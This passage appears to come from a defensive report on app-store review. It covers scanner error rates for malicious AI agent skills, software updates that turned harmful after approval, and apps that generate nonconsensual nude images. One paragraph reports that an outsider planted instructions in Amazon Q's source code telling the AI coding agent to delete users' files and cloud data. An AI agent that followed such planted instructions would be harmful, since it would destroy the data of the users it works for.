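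The 0.16% base rate is uncertain. Liu and colleagues call their count of 157 malicious skills a lower bound. They rechecked 413 of the 4,130 skills that had looked suspicious but hadn't met their standard for confirmation, and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed. If that holds for all 4,130, there were about 80 more, which would raise the base rate to 0.24%. Most of the 413 contained triggers that hadn't gone off during the one-minute test, so the true number could be even higher. Under Yang and colleagues' stricter labels, the base rate would fall to about 0.1%. Snyk's researchers confirmed 76 malicious skills among 3,984, or 1.9%, though they didn't have time to check every flag.

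These rates also describe skills already in a catalogue, and the base rate among new submissions may differ. It can jump when one attacker uploads hundreds of copies in a day.

Scanners may raise false alarms more often on a real hub than in tests. In the ClawHub audit results that Yang and colleagues collected, AI-Infra-Guard reported at least one finding of high severity or above, enough to count as a block, for 28% of skills. In their own test, it flagged at most 13.6% of harmless skills. If 1% of ClawHub's skills are malicious, at most one in 28 of the ClawHub flags can be correct.

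A scanner that flags very little can have much higher precision. With the error rates from MalSkillBench, VirusTotal's precision would be about 69% if 1% of skills were malicious, but it would miss 784 of every 1,000 malicious skills. The scanner in *MalSkills* (2026) flagged only 620 of about 150,000 skills. The paper confirmed 400 of those as malicious, a precision of 65%, but nobody knows how many malicious skills the scanner missed.

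A sensible store might block a skill on a VirusTotal match but only send it for a closer look after a flag from skill-vetter.

### How false alarms add up

In the earlier example of 10,000 independent checks, about 63% of harmless apps set off at least one alarm. If each check errs ten times less often, wrongly flagging one harmless app in 100,000, the share is still:

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%

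If 60,000 harmless new apps arrived in a month, the many checks run on each app would wrongly flag about 5,700 of them, or 9.5%, even if each check were right 99.999% of the time. To keep that share below 1%, each check could err only about once in a million times.

Real checks aren't independent. Several may flag the same unusual piece of code, which concentrates the false alarms on fewer apps. If all 10,000 checks erred on exactly the same apps, only one app in 100,000 would get a false alarm.

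The share of skills flagged on Skills.sh depends heavily on how many of its five scanners must flag a skill for it to count. At least one scanner flagged 31% of skills, at least two flagged 8.7%, and all five flagged 0.12%. The share also rises when counted by project. In a larger set of 62,219 skills on the same hub, at least one scanner flagged 19% of skills, but 46% of the projects they came from contained at least one flagged skill, because a project with many skills has many chances of a flag.

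Requiring scanners to agree reduces false alarms but increases misses. Suppose two independent scanners each miss 10% of malicious skills and flag 10% of harmless ones. If one flag is enough to block a skill, the pair misses 1% of malicious skills and blocks 19% of harmless ones. If both scanners must flag it, the pair misses 19% of malicious skills and blocks 1% of harmless ones. Either rule helps less when the scanners tend to make the same mistakes.

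### Android apps and extensions

Research on Android malware is much older, and early studies reported nearly perfect F1 scores of up to 0.99. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) argued that two testing mistakes had commonly inflated such scores. Many test sets contained an unrealistically high share of malware, which raises precision for the reason shown above. Researchers had also trained classifiers on apps newer than the ones in the test, which a store can't do when it reviews new apps.

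Classifiers get worse as software changes. *Moirae* (2026) reports a test of Android classifiers trained on apps from 2011 to 2016. One classifier's accuracy fell from 92.5% on 2017 apps to 61.5% on 2021 apps, and another's F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.60. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) also found a clear decline as the gap between training and test apps grew.

*DRMD* (2025) explains that developers add new features to harmless apps, while malware makers imitate harmless apps more closely. Retraining helps, but the extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) found that even retrained classifiers may not stay consistent. AI coding tools could speed up the decline by changing what ordinary apps look like, but that is a guess, because the apps in the *Moirae* test predate vibe coding.

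A detector that uses a language model may lose accuracy more slowly. The agent in *Moirae*, which runs each app and examines its behaviour, stayed between 87% and 92% accurate over all five years without any training on older samples. But its model was presumably trained on text written after 2021, so the apps weren't really newer than its training data. The agent also missed about 23% of the malware from 2021, partly because some harmful behaviour never started during the test.

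For browser extensions, most of the evidence concerns precision. The classifier in *I Spy with My Little Eye* (2016) examined 42,110 extensions in the Chrome Web Store and flagged 90 for spying on users' browsing. The paper confirms 65 of these, a precision of 72%, and suggests that other spying extensions went undetected. It also cites a Google study in which recall rose from 77% to 91% after Google added malicious extensions from a two-week period to the training data.

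General antivirus engines do badly at detecting malicious extensions. *Did I Vet You Before?* (2024) found that they detected only 1% of the extensions that the Chrome Web Store had flagged as malware. The benchmark was Google's verdicts rather than independent ground truth, but different definitions of malware alone can't easily explain so large a gap.

The number of VS Code extensions judged malicious depends heavily on how many antivirus engines must flag them. *Developers Are Victims Too* (2024) found 835 extensions flagged by at least one engine on VirusTotal, but counted as malicious only the 26 flagged by four or more. The true number could be lower or higher, since several engines can make the same mistake and only one may detect a new attack.

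Confirmed malicious extensions are also hard to obtain for testing. *JavaSith* (2025) reports that its scanner caught every malicious sample, but the test set had only about 20 items, including some recreated from descriptions. A scanner that misses one attack in ten could easily get a perfect score on a set that small.

### Phone apps and games

The base-rate calculation and the trade-off between misses and false alarms apply to any store. The percentages measured on skills probably don't carry over to phone apps, whose packages are harder to read, which could lead to more misses than in the skill tests. A study cited by Wu and colleagues found that 14 of the top 100 apps on Google Play use React Native, one of the frameworks that cause this difficulty.

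Other differences favour the phone stores. Apps must declare many of their permissions in a standard form, and the phone limits what they can access, so a scanner has clearer evidence. Apple and Google can also see a developer's history, earlier versions and user complaints, which the scanners in these tests could not. So their combined systems may do much better than a single scanner that examines one folder.

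Scanners' accuracy on games is even harder to judge from this evidence. Games rarely need to read saved passwords, so this behavior is a stronger sign of malware in a game than in a skill. But an attacker can hide a few lines of code in many places in a large game, and there seems to be no comparable public test of scanners on games. Apple, Google and Valve haven't published miss or false-alarm rates for their scanners.

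## Why approval of one version does not settle later behaviour

When a store approves an app, its reviewers and scanners have observed one version under test conditions, usually for a short time. That is good evidence of how this version behaves under those conditions. But users will run the app for months on their own devices, with their own data, and most will later run versions written after the review.

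An app's behaviour also depends on things outside the package. If the AI company that reads receipts for the teacher's budgeting app replaces its model next month, the app may read amounts differently or start offering financial advice, even though its code hasn't changed. Because the teacher doesn't submit a new version, Apple has no update to review.

### How an approved product changes

The most visible change is an update. A store that reviews updates at least gets a chance to inspect the new code.

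Many apps also fetch content, settings or code from a server while they run. Honest developers often do this, for example to show today's news or to switch on a feature for a few users first. An app with ten on-off settings on its server has 1,024 possible configurations, and a reviewer will probably see only one. Some dishonest developers use the server to show the reviewer a harmless app and certain users a different one. *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (Tsai, 2026) quotes WIRED, which found this in a network of disguised sexual-image apps.

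The person in control can change too. A developer may sell a product or lose the account to a thief, and whoever takes over gets its approval, good ratings and installed users. In May 2026, someone hijacked the Steam listing of Rodent Race, a family-friendly game, and replaced it with malware posing as a horror game called Beyond The Dark, according to VGC. Valve removed it about a week and a half after the malicious update, according to Spilled's *Valve pulls free Steam horror game Beyond the Dark after malware discovery*. The game never had more than five players at once during that time, so the damage was probably small.

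Some apps write new programs for their users. Nobody can review those programs in advance, because they don't exist until a user asks for them.

### Malware on Steam

In March 2026, the FBI's Seattle office asked people who had installed infected Steam games to come forward. Its notice, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Calls for Help to Track Steam Malware Campaign*, named seven games and said that the attacker had mainly targeted users between May 2024 and January 2026. The passages quoted there don't say which games were harmful from the start. Other accounts answer the question for only some of them:

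| Game | When it became harmful |
|---|---|
| BlockBlasters | With an update on 30 August 2025, a month after release |
| Chemia | When a hacker added malware to it, by July 2025 |
| PirateFi | Unclear, but within six days of its release in February 2025 |
| Dashverse, also called DashFPS | Unclear |
| Lampy | Unclear |
| Lunara | Unclear |
| Tokenova | Unclear |

The best-documented case is BlockBlasters, a simple platform game that came out on 31 July 2025 and collected hundreds of positive reviews, according to Tan's (2025) analysis for the security company G DATA. A patch on 30 August added programs that stole login details and data from cryptocurrency wallets. Valve removed the game around 22 September, so the harmful version was available for about three weeks.

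The evidence is less clear on whether PirateFi's first build contained malware. Up to 1,500 people downloaded the game between 6 and 12 February 2025, according to TechRepublic's *Steam Malware Alert* (2025). TechRadar's *Valve advises full system reset if you've downloaded this Steam game* quotes Valve as saying that the developer had "uploaded builds that contained suspected malware". That could mean the first build or one from a few days later. Lampy was still on Steam when Destructoid covered the FBI's notice, and the FBI had not revealed how Lampy was infected.

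Outsiders found several of these games before Valve acted. The security company Prodaft published its findings on Chemia on 23 July 2025, and the game was still available two days later, as Tom's Hardware (2025) reported. A YouTuber investigated Beyond The Dark after being asked to. Steam developers can generally update a released game without another review, which would explain how a patch like the one for BlockBlasters could reach players directly.

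In July 2026, federal agents arrested a 21-year-old Florida man accused of financing and marketing the infected games. The criminal complaint, quoted in Local 10's *Feds accuse Broward man in video game malware conspiracy* (2026), alleges that the group launched eight games "embedded with malware", infected the devices of about 8,000 customers and stole at least $220,000 from about 80 cryptocurrency wallets. No court has ruled on these allegations. The complaint's wording suggests that all eight games were harmful at launch, but Tan's account of the August patch contradicts this for BlockBlasters.

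If the allegations are right, Steam's entry fee was no obstacle, because eight games would have cost $800 in fees, less than 0.4% of the money stolen.

### How much BlockBlasters stole

News reports commonly put the losses from BlockBlasters at $150,000, but they differ on what the figure covers and how many people lost money. The figure comes from ZachXBT, an anonymous cryptocurrency investigator, whose original post, quoted by GamesRadar+, said "$150K+". Dataconomy (2025) gives the estimate as $150,000 from 261 Steam accounts and adds that vx-underground, which tracks malware, counted 478 victims.

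A streamer raising money for cancer treatment lost $32,000. Tom's Hardware's *Florida man arrested after allegedly stealing $220,000 in crypto* includes that loss in the $150,000 total, so adding the two would count it twice. 404 Media checked the streamer's loss against an archive of the stream and blockchain records, which makes it the most firmly established part of the total.

The $220,000 in the complaint is compatible with this estimate because it covers all eight games. If both figures are right, BlockBlasters accounts for about two-thirds of the total. The numbers of victims differ more, probably because they measure different things. An infected account may belong to somebody with no cryptocurrency to steal, and the complaint's figures work out to about one emptied wallet for every 100 infected devices.

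There could be 261 victims even though Tan found just over 100 downloads since the August patch, because people who had installed the game earlier could also receive the patch. The best available estimate is therefore that at most a few hundred accounts lost roughly $150,000 in total, though only the $32,000 has been independently checked.

### Apple's bait-and-switch removals

In 2025, Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps because their developers had changed them after review to commit financial fraud. That equals about 2.7% of the roughly 2.2 million apps in its store. Apple also rejected over 22,000 submissions that year for hidden or undocumented features. The two categories don't match exactly, but the figures suggest that Apple catches a lot of this deception only after approval.

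The 59,000 removals show that bait-and-switch is common and that Apple finds some of it, but not how much Apple misses. Apple also hasn't said how long the apps were available or how many people installed them, and an app removed within an hour counts the same as one that defrauded people for a year.

Apple added guideline 2.5.19 on 16 October 2026 (Mendes, 2026, *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification*). It covers apps that misrepresent their purpose during review and reveal harmful features after approval. Developers who break it risk removal of the app and expulsion from Apple's developer program, according to *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes* (Rechsteiner, 2026).

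Apple's rule changes less than its announcement suggests. Apple said it already prohibited hidden features, and *Apple's rule 2.3.14 bans discount prices in App Store creative assets* (Rijo, 2026) describes a different guideline as the only wholly new one in that update. Tsai objects that Apple is strengthening the wording of an existing ban even though App Review can't defend against bait-and-switch.

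Tsai is right that a new rule doesn't help anyone detect the behaviour, because a reviewer who saw a harmless app in September would see the same one in November. The rule may still help after detection, if it lets Apple close an account at once instead of arguing about which guideline applies.

### Apps that build other apps

In guideline 2.5.2, Apple requires an app to be self-contained and forbids it to download or run code that adds or changes features, to help keep the running version the same as the reviewed one. Otherwise a developer could submit an almost empty app and send the real program later.

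The ban has exceptions. Apps that teach programming may run downloaded code in limited circumstances, provided the user can see and edit it. Apple also allows certain small web-based programs, such as mini games, inside a larger app, and holds the larger app's developer responsible for them.

Vibe-coding apps fit badly into these rules. Replit, Vibecode and Anything let a person describe a program on a phone, then build it and show it running. In early 2026, Apple held back updates to Replit and Vibecode, and in March it removed Anything from the store. Apple said that an app may not run code that changes its own functions or those of other apps, and that it was applying a long-standing rule and had not singled out vibe coding.

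The developers objected that a tool for making software needs a preview, because people have to try a program to know whether it works. Dhruv Amin, a co-founder of Anything, said that the company had offered to move its previews to a web browser and that Apple had rejected that version too. Some critics suspected a commercial motive, because Apple makes its own programming tool, Xcode, and earns commissions from apps sold through its store.

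Apple's concern about review is reasonable, because if an approved app can run any program its user describes, Apple can learn very little from reviewing it about what it will do. But the danger depends on who receives the generated program, and a ban on all previews does not make that distinction. A person who asks for a tip calculator and tries it alone can mostly harm only themselves, and the phone confines the program to the host app's sandbox. If users can publish their programs to one another inside the app, the app has become a store with its own review problem.

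### Extensions that turned harmful

Browsers and code editors normally update extensions automatically, so a harmful version can reach most users without any action on their part. Three extensions with large audiences turned harmful this way in 2025:

| Extension | Users or installs | Harmful version published | Discovery made public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust Wallet, for Chrome | about 1 million | 24 December 2025 | 25 December 2025 | about a day |
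| Amazon Q, for VS Code | nearly 1 million | 17 July 2025 | 23 July 2025 | 6 days |
| Urban VPN Proxy, for Chrome | about 6 million | 9 July 2025 | 15 December 2025 | 5 months |

Trust Wallet stores cryptocurrency. An attacker used a leaked publishing key to upload a version of its Chrome extension that stole the codes protecting users' wallets, and that version passed the Chrome Web Store's review. Trust Wallet put the losses at about $8.5 million.

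In a normal update to its AI coding assistant, Amazon Q, Amazon published instructions for the AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud data. An outsider had got them into the public source code. Amazon said a mistake in the code kept them from working, so the attack apparently harmed nobody.

Urban VPN Proxy promised privacy, but according to Koi, an update made it collect users' conversations with AI chatbots by default. Google had given the extension its "Featured" badge, which is supposed to mark extensions that follow its recommended practices.

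The difference in delay probably comes partly from what the victims could notice. People quickly see that their money is gone, and cryptocurrency transfers leave a public record. Someone whose conversations are copied sees nothing unusual, and the extension keeps working. A store that relies on user reports will therefore tend to find theft much sooner than spying.

### Rescans

A rescan checks an unchanged product against newer knowledge. Once a security company identifies a web address as malicious, a store can search its whole catalogue for that address. When ClawHub adopted VirusTotal's scanner after the ClawHavoc attack, OpenClaw said it would rescan every active skill daily.

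The cost of scanning depends on the scanner and the model. With GPT-5.4, scanning the 67,453 ClawHub skills in Koc and colleagues' dataset once would cost about $2,000 using Cisco's single prompt and about $37,000 using the agent-based scanner, at the prices Yang and colleagues estimated. With a small open model, even the agent-based scanner would cost less than $340. A store could run the cheap scan every day and use the expensive one only for skills that have changed or attracted complaints.

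Daily rescans can also cause new false alarms. If a scanner newly and wrongly flagged one harmless skill in 1,000 each day, ClawHub would have about 67 more false alarms a day. This could easily happen with scanners whose verdicts vary from run to run.

Rescanning the files can't detect a change on the developer's server. The store has to run the product again, preferably under conditions that resemble ordinary use, and compare the results with the first review.

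### Comparing versions

Comparing the new version with the old one, as Apple's AI tools do, shows the reviewer what changed. The BlockBlasters patch added functions that Tan calls uncommon in legitimate games, such as collecting login details and looking for antivirus products. Even without understanding the whole game, a reviewer could have asked why a month-old platformer now needed them.

AI coding tools make it harder to compare an update with the approved version. If a tool rewrites half of a budgeting app to add bill reminders, the list of changed lines will be too long to be useful. The store can learn more by comparing how the two versions behave, such as which permissions they request, which files they open and which servers they contact. An update that adds reminders needs to send notifications, but it doesn't need to read the user's contacts.

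Apple rejects updates far less often than new apps. In 2025 it rejected nearly 800,000 updates, about 11% of the roughly 7.3 million update submissions implied by the earlier estimates. The same estimates put the rejection rate for new apps at about two-thirds. Updates may have fewer faults because the app has already passed review once, or reviewers may give them less attention. Apple's figures can't separate the two explanations.

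### Permission limits

Permission limits reduce the damage from a harmful version even if nobody detects it. The iPhone isolates apps from each other, so a malicious patch to a game cannot simply copy the passwords saved in a browser. A Windows game usually runs with the same access as the person who started it, which is why the infected Steam games could search for wallets and browser data.

If an update to a Chrome extension requests permissions that require a new warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts them. This protects users only if the attack needs new permissions. Trust Wallet already handled users' wallets, so the attacker didn't need any. Nor would someone attacking through a browser extension that could read every page from the start.

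A store therefore has to decide at the first review how much access to allow, based on what the product could do if its owner became malicious. A colour picker that can access every website is riskier than it looks from its current code. Agent skills are the hardest case because they normally have all the agent's permissions.

### Staged release

In a staged release, an update goes to a small share of users first and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a product has a million users, all of whom update automatically, and the share rises from 1% on the first day to 10% on the second and 100% on the third. The store discovers on the third day that the update is harmful. The result depends on whether the last stage has already begun:

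| Moment of discovery | Users exposed, staged release | Users exposed, immediate full release |
|---|---|---|
| Day three, before the last stage | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Day three, after the last stage | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

If the store stops the release in time, it protects 900,000 people. If it acts a few hours later, everyone will already have received the harmful version, although most will have had it for less than a day instead of three. If each stage lasted three days, only 10,000 people would be exposed when the harm was discovered on the third day.

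Staging can also delay the discovery of a problem, because fewer people have the update and can notice it. Suppose one affected user in 20,000 reports the problem each day, and the store investigates after five reports. With a full release, 50 reports arrive on the first day, so the store starts investigating within hours, but a million people already have the update. With a staged release, about one report arrives every two days at the 1% stage and about five a day at the 10% stage. The store would probably start investigating late on the second day, but only 100,000 people would have the update by then.

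Staged rollout works badly for products with few users. BlockBlasters had just over 100 downloads after its harmful patch, so a 1% stage would have reached about one person. Staged rollout also fails when harm takes months to find. Urban VPN Proxy's update would have passed through any reasonable set of stages long before Koi published its findings. The theft from Trust Wallet, by contrast, became public after about a day, and a 1% stage would have limited it to some 10,000 users.

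Apple, Google Play and the Chrome Web Store all offer gradual releases, but the developer normally decides whether to use them. The option is designed for honest developers who worry about bugs, and an attacker would release to everyone at once. To protect users against malicious updates, the store would have to require gradual release, at least for updates that change permissions or come from an account that has recently changed hands.

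Mandatory staged releases would also delay urgent repairs. If criminals are already using a security hole in an app, releasing the fix to 1% of users first leaves the other 99% exposed for another day. A store could let urgent repairs skip the stages, but attackers would then describe their updates as urgent repairs, so somebody would have to check each request.

### Remote removal

Removing a product from the store stops new installations but doesn't necessarily affect copies people already have. Some platforms can also act on those copies. Google can disable a malicious extension in users' browsers, and VS Code can automatically uninstall an extension that Microsoft has identified as malicious.

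Removing a harmful program doesn't undo the harm, because a thief still has any passwords it copied, and it may have installed other programs. Valve told PC Magazine that it had removed the infected builds and emailed players who had launched them, according to Bounding Into Comics' *Steam Users Urged to Check Devices After FBI Malware Warning*. After PirateFi, Valve advised players to check for malware or consider resetting their computers completely. Users need a warning with the dates the harmful version was available and a list of what it could have taken, so they can decide whether to change their passwords or move their money.

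False alarms do more harm at this stage than before publication, because a mistaken remote removal takes a working product away from everybody who depends on it, while a mistaken rejection delays its release. If the budgeting app stores a household's records only on the phone, deleting the app could also destroy them. A store can reduce that risk by first blocking new installations and switching off the suspicious version without deleting its data, then restoring it if the alarm was false.

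## Scams, copies and unsafe content that code scanning cannot judge

The infected Steam games contained password-stealing programs, which a thorough enough scan could in principle have found. Many harmful products contain no malicious code. They may instead break store rules through their price, their promises, their resemblance to another product, or the images they generate at a user's request.

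*Broken Promises*, a January 2026 report by the Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog group, reports that DreamFace, an app that makes AI videos from photos, offered subscriptions from $19.99 a week to $119.99 a year. Paying weekly for a year would cost about $1,039. The weekly price may suit someone who wants the app for one weekend and then cancels, but it can mislead someone who thinks $19.99 is a single payment. To judge the offer, a reviewer has to look at the payment screen and decide whether an ordinary customer would understand it.

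An app's claims are also hard to check by scanning its code. A program that shows a random number under the heading "blood pressure" would pass a malware scan, though it could persuade a sick person not to see a doctor. A bank's logo can be legitimate or fraudulent, depending on whether the bank submitted the app. A language model can notice some of these problems by comparing an app's screenshots with its description, but it may also need facts from outside the submission, such as who owns a brand or what a phone's sensors can measure.

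### Apps that undress people in photos

A "nudify" app turns a photo of a clothed person into a picture or video in which they appear naked. Some apps do this from a typed request, while face-swap apps put the person's face on someone else's body. The same face-swapping code can put a friend's face on a cartoon pirate. The result is abusive because of the choice of body and the lack of consent, neither of which is in the code.

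For its January report, the Tech Transparency Project searched Apple's and Google's stores for "nudify" and "undress" and tested dozens of the top results, plus dozens of apps from a list CNBC supplied. The testers uploaded AI-made pictures of women who don't exist and used only free features. They found 55 apps on Google Play and 47 on the App Store that could undress the women. Since 38 were in both stores, there were 64 different apps. The group later described "more than 100", counting the shared ones twice.

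The analytics firm AppMagic estimated that people had downloaded these apps more than 705 million times and spent $117 million in them. Many of the apps are general photo and video tools, so the totals don't show how many people made sexual images or how many they made.

In April, the Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* examined how users find such apps. The testers set up new accounts, searched each store for seven terms, including "nudify", "deepfake" and "face swap", and tested the top ten results each time:

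| | Apple App Store | Google Play |
|---|---|---|
| Different apps in the results | 46 | 49 |
| Apps that could undress women | 18 (39%) | 20 (41%) |
| Apps Apple or Google removed afterwards | 15 | 7 |

The percentages apply to these search results, not to the stores as a whole. The group also chose its sample differently than in January, so the lower number of apps doesn't show an improvement.

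The stores also promoted some of the apps. An ad for a nudify app was the top result in three of the Apple searches, and two of the Google searches produced a row of ads that included openly pornographic apps. When the testers typed "AI NS", Apple's search box suggested "image to video ai nsfw", and searching for that phrase led to more nudify apps. In all, Apple's suggestions led to nine nudify apps and Google's to two.

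Search data could help reviewers as well as users. If people who search for "undress" keep installing an app listed as a fashion editor, the store learns something about the app that isn't in its code or description. The keywords a developer pays to advertise under are useful in the same way. Checking the top ten results for seven search terms takes at most 70 tests, which is very little work for Apple or Google.

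### What counts as a violation

Some of the developers disputed the findings. In the April tests, Kindroid, an app for creating AI companions, blocked a request to show a woman topless but allowed one to show her in a bikini. Kindroid said its filter had worked as designed and that swimwear isn't sexual content. A lawyer for Reface, a face-swap app, said Google had investigated the app after the January report and found that it complied with every policy.

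The Tech Transparency Project counted apps that produce bikini pictures because Google bans apps that "degrade or objectify people", so its totals are higher than a count of apps that produce nudity would be. It also counted some apps that showed sexual templates on the home screen but that testers never ran because the features cost money. Both choices are defensible, and a bikini picture of a classmate can be used for bullying, but a store needs a definition that two reviewers would apply the same way.

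Other cases are indisputable. Best Body AI, an iPhone app that appeared in the search for "nudify", showed a woman naked from the waist up after the testers typed "remove all clothes". Magic AI, an Android app, offered a template called "AI remove clothes" with instructions to upload a photo of a real person. A reviewer could have seen the template just by opening the app, unless the developer added it after approval.

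Some developers may not know what their own apps can do. Uncensored AI, an iPhone app by a developer in Tokyo, sent users' requests to Grok, the AI model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and produced a topless picture when tested. The developer said they'd had "no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content". Grok's own app refused such requests in the same tests. The output evidently depends on the filters around a model as well as on the model itself, and a developer who builds an app in a weekend may assume that the AI company has already added those filters.

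### Removals, a legal demand and new rules

After the January report, Apple told CNBC that it had removed 28 of the apps and warned other developers that they had to fix theirs. The Tech Transparency Project counted 27 removals. Google removed 31 apps. Less than three months later, similar apps appeared at the top of both stores' search results. Google said in April that it investigates violations when people report them. Neither company answered the group's question about how the apps had passed review.

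San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, wrote to Apple and Google in July 2026 about 13 face-swapping apps, eight from Apple's store and five from Google's. He accused the companies of "aiding and abetting" the sale of illegal images, because they host the apps, process the payments and keep a share, according to TechSpot. He gave them 28 days to remove the apps and cut ties with the developers, according to Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits* (2026). Malwarebytes dates the letters to 17 July, but ABA Journal's *Apple, Google benefit from harmful 'nudify' apps, San Francisco argues* dates them to that Thursday, the 16th.

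The headline of 9to5Mac's *Apple ordered to remove 8 AI nonconsensual undressing apps* overstates the force of the cease-and-desist letters, which are demands that may come before a lawsuit, not court orders. Still, Chiu's argument could matter more to the stores than another list of bad apps. If a court accepted it, a store could be liable for taking its usual share of up to 30% from such an app, and removing the app after a complaint might not be enough.

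In June 2026 Apple changed its rules to make developers responsible for removing forbidden material from their apps. If Apple finds any, it asks the developer to remove it and provide a plan to do better, and it may take the app down until the developer can show improvement, according to MacRumors. A second revision in October, announced on a developer news page now headed *Siri AI is now open to all developers*, explicitly covers intimate images of people who haven't consented, including AI-generated ones. Developers must now prevent such images as well as remove them, and those without adequate safeguards risk removal from the store.

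Apple had already banned nudify apps, and the new rule usefully adds a duty to have safeguards. Developers could previously say that a user had misused a harmless tool, but Apple can now reject a photo editor that doesn't filter requests for nudity, even if nobody has abused it yet. Apple hasn't defined an adequate safeguard, though, and filters will probably still miss some of these requests.

In the same announcement, Apple said it had kept over 150,000 apps with safety issues from reaching customers in 2025. That figure seems to be the 151,159 rejections listed under Safety in its transparency report. If so, it counts submissions rather than apps, and some of those apps may have reached customers later, after their developers fixed the problem.

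### Why a few prompts cannot clear a generative app

Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swap apps by hand, and 109 could make nonconsensual nudes, according to Indicator, a publication about digital deception. Another 16 refused some attempts but not all, so about 81% of the apps complied at least once. A tester who stopped after the first refusal could have approved some of those 16 by mistake. Eric Zeng, one of the researchers, told Indicator that the underlying models weren't designed to prevent this use and that neither the developers nor the stores were taking the necessary precautions.

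A reviewer sees only a small sample of what a generative app can produce, because the app accepts any photo with any request and may respond differently to the same request on another day. A calculator is easier to test because it always gives the same answer to the same sum, so a few well-chosen tests reveal a lot about it.

The size of the sample limits what a clean result can prove. Suppose an app gives in to a share *p* of forbidden requests. The chance that it refuses *n* requests in a row is:

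(1 − p)^n

An app that complies with 5% of forbidden requests has a 60% chance of refusing ten in a row. The table shows the highest failure rate compatible with an unbroken run of refusals, at the usual 95% confidence level. It assumes each test takes 20 seconds.

| Forbidden requests, all refused | Testing time | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 minutes | 26% |
| 30 | 10 minutes | 9.5% |
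| 100 | 33 minutes | 3% |
| 300 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 1% |
| 3,000 | about 17 hours | 0.1% |

The testing in the first row takes about as long as Apple's reviewers may have for an average submission. Even 3,000 refusals would not rule out a serious problem in a popular app. If users made 100,000 forbidden requests and one in 1,000 succeeded, they would get 100 abusive images.

The situation is worse than the table suggests, because users don't pick their requests at random. A person who gets a refusal can rephrase, then share wording that works with thousands of others. Users may also write in a language the reviewer didn't try. The iPhone version of WonderSnap, a video app in the January tests, refused to make a woman topless, but the Android version did it, so testing one version doesn't show that the other is safe.

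Failures are much easier to prove, since a single forbidden picture is enough, so the limits of sampling don't excuse the stores for carrying most of the apps in the two reports. The testers generally needed only one or two plainly worded requests to get such a picture, and they had no access to paid features. Apple requires developers to give its reviewers full access, so a reviewer could have run the same test more thoroughly in the few minutes a review usually takes.

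A store could automate much of this work. A script or an AI agent could upload invented faces to every new app that edits photos, try a few hundred forbidden requests, and pass any suspicious picture to a person. The store would have to keep some of the requests secret, because developers could otherwise block exactly those phrases. It would also have to repeat the test from time to time, because an app can become more or less strict. DreamFace made a topless video in January, but by the spring it would produce nothing more revealing than a bikini.

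### When a game is a copy

To find copies, a store must first decide which similarities matter. Games in a genre are expected to resemble one another, and copyright generally protects a game's artwork and text but not its rules. In 2012 a US court ruled against Xio, a company whose game copied the look of Tetris, although anyone may make a game about fitting falling blocks together.

A similarity scanner turns each game's icon, screenshots, name, description and code into lists of features, then looks for pairs with a lot in common. If it simply counts shared features, it will flag whole genres. A better method gives more weight to rare features. In this invented example, a feature found in one game out of ten earns one point, one in a hundred earns two, and so on:

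| Shared feature | Share of games that have it | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Grid of coloured gems | 1 in 10 | 1 |
| Swapping neighbouring pieces | 1 in 10 | 1 |
| Three stars for a perfect level | 1 in 10 | 1 |
| The same drawing of a fox | 1 in 10,000 | 4 |

Two unrelated gem games that share the first three features score 3. A gem game and a word game that share only the fox score 4, so the scanner ranks the second pair as more suspicious even though it shares fewer features.

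The matching fox doesn't prove copying, because both studios may have bought it from a shop that sells ready-made art, or one company may have made both games. AI image tools could make similarity scores less reliable, because two developers who ask for "a cute fox in a scarf" may get pictures so alike that they would once have been strong evidence of copying. A store could list widely sold artwork and give matches on it less weight, but it can't list the pictures that a model draws on request.

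A store also can't tell from similarity who copied whom. Nor can it assume that the first product to arrive is the original, because a copy may get there sooner. Wordle was a free word game on a website when copies of it appeared on the App Store in January 2022. There was no official Wordle app, so a scanner limited to Apple's catalogue would have found no original to compare them with. Apple removed several of the copies after players complained. AI coding tools make it easier for a copy to arrive first, since a developer may be able to reproduce a simple game within days of seeing it online.

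Names and icons are easier to check. Apple's rule 4.1(c), quoted by 9to5Mac, forbids developers from using another developer's icon, brand or product name in their app's icon or name without approval. A program can search for protected names, so a person only has to check whether the developer has permission. Apple's older rule against copying "the latest popular app" requires much more judgment, because successful apps also attract honest competitors.

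Copies reach console stores too, though Sony, Nintendo and Microsoft control who may publish there. *The Last Hope: Dead Zone Survival*, which appeared on Nintendo's Switch store in 2023 and later disappeared from it, imitated the premise and characters of Sony's *The Last of Us* so closely that critics mocked it. A store reviewer who only checked that such a game installs and runs would find nothing wrong. The reviewer would have to recognize the original, which is easy for a famous game but very hard for one by a small studio.

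### Spam rules and honest look-alikes

In 2025, Apple rejected 371,000 submissions as copies, spam or otherwise misleading, about 4% of everything it reviewed. The figure includes both fake banking apps and identical flashlight apps from a single developer, and it doesn't show how many of the developers were innocent.

The small studio that told Mobilegamer.biz it had been flagged for generic gameplay had a problem that is harder to fix than a crash. A developer accused of copying has to prove that the work is original or change the game until it looks different. Dated sketches and project files could support an honest studio's case. A vibe coder may have little to show except a conversation with an AI tool, and may not know whether the tool reproduced somebody else's design.

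Apple's June 2026 rule on crowded categories affects apps already in the store as well as new ones. Previously, Apple said it would reject new flashlight or fortune-telling apps unless they offered a "unique, high-quality experience". The new wording, as MacRumors quotes it, also allows Apple to remove existing apps in such categories if the apps don't attract customers or their developers don't update or improve them.

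Removing abandoned flashlight apps saves users some searching and leaves Apple with fewer updates to review. But popularity is a poor test of whether an app is a copy, because a successful imitation attracts many customers, while an original timer for people with a rare disability may attract only 20. The rule sets no minimum number of customers and no deadline for attracting them. This matters to newcomers in those categories because most new iPhone apps get very few ratings. The rule also gives developers a reason to submit pointless updates to make an app look active, which would add to the review queue.

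### Games made inside Roblox

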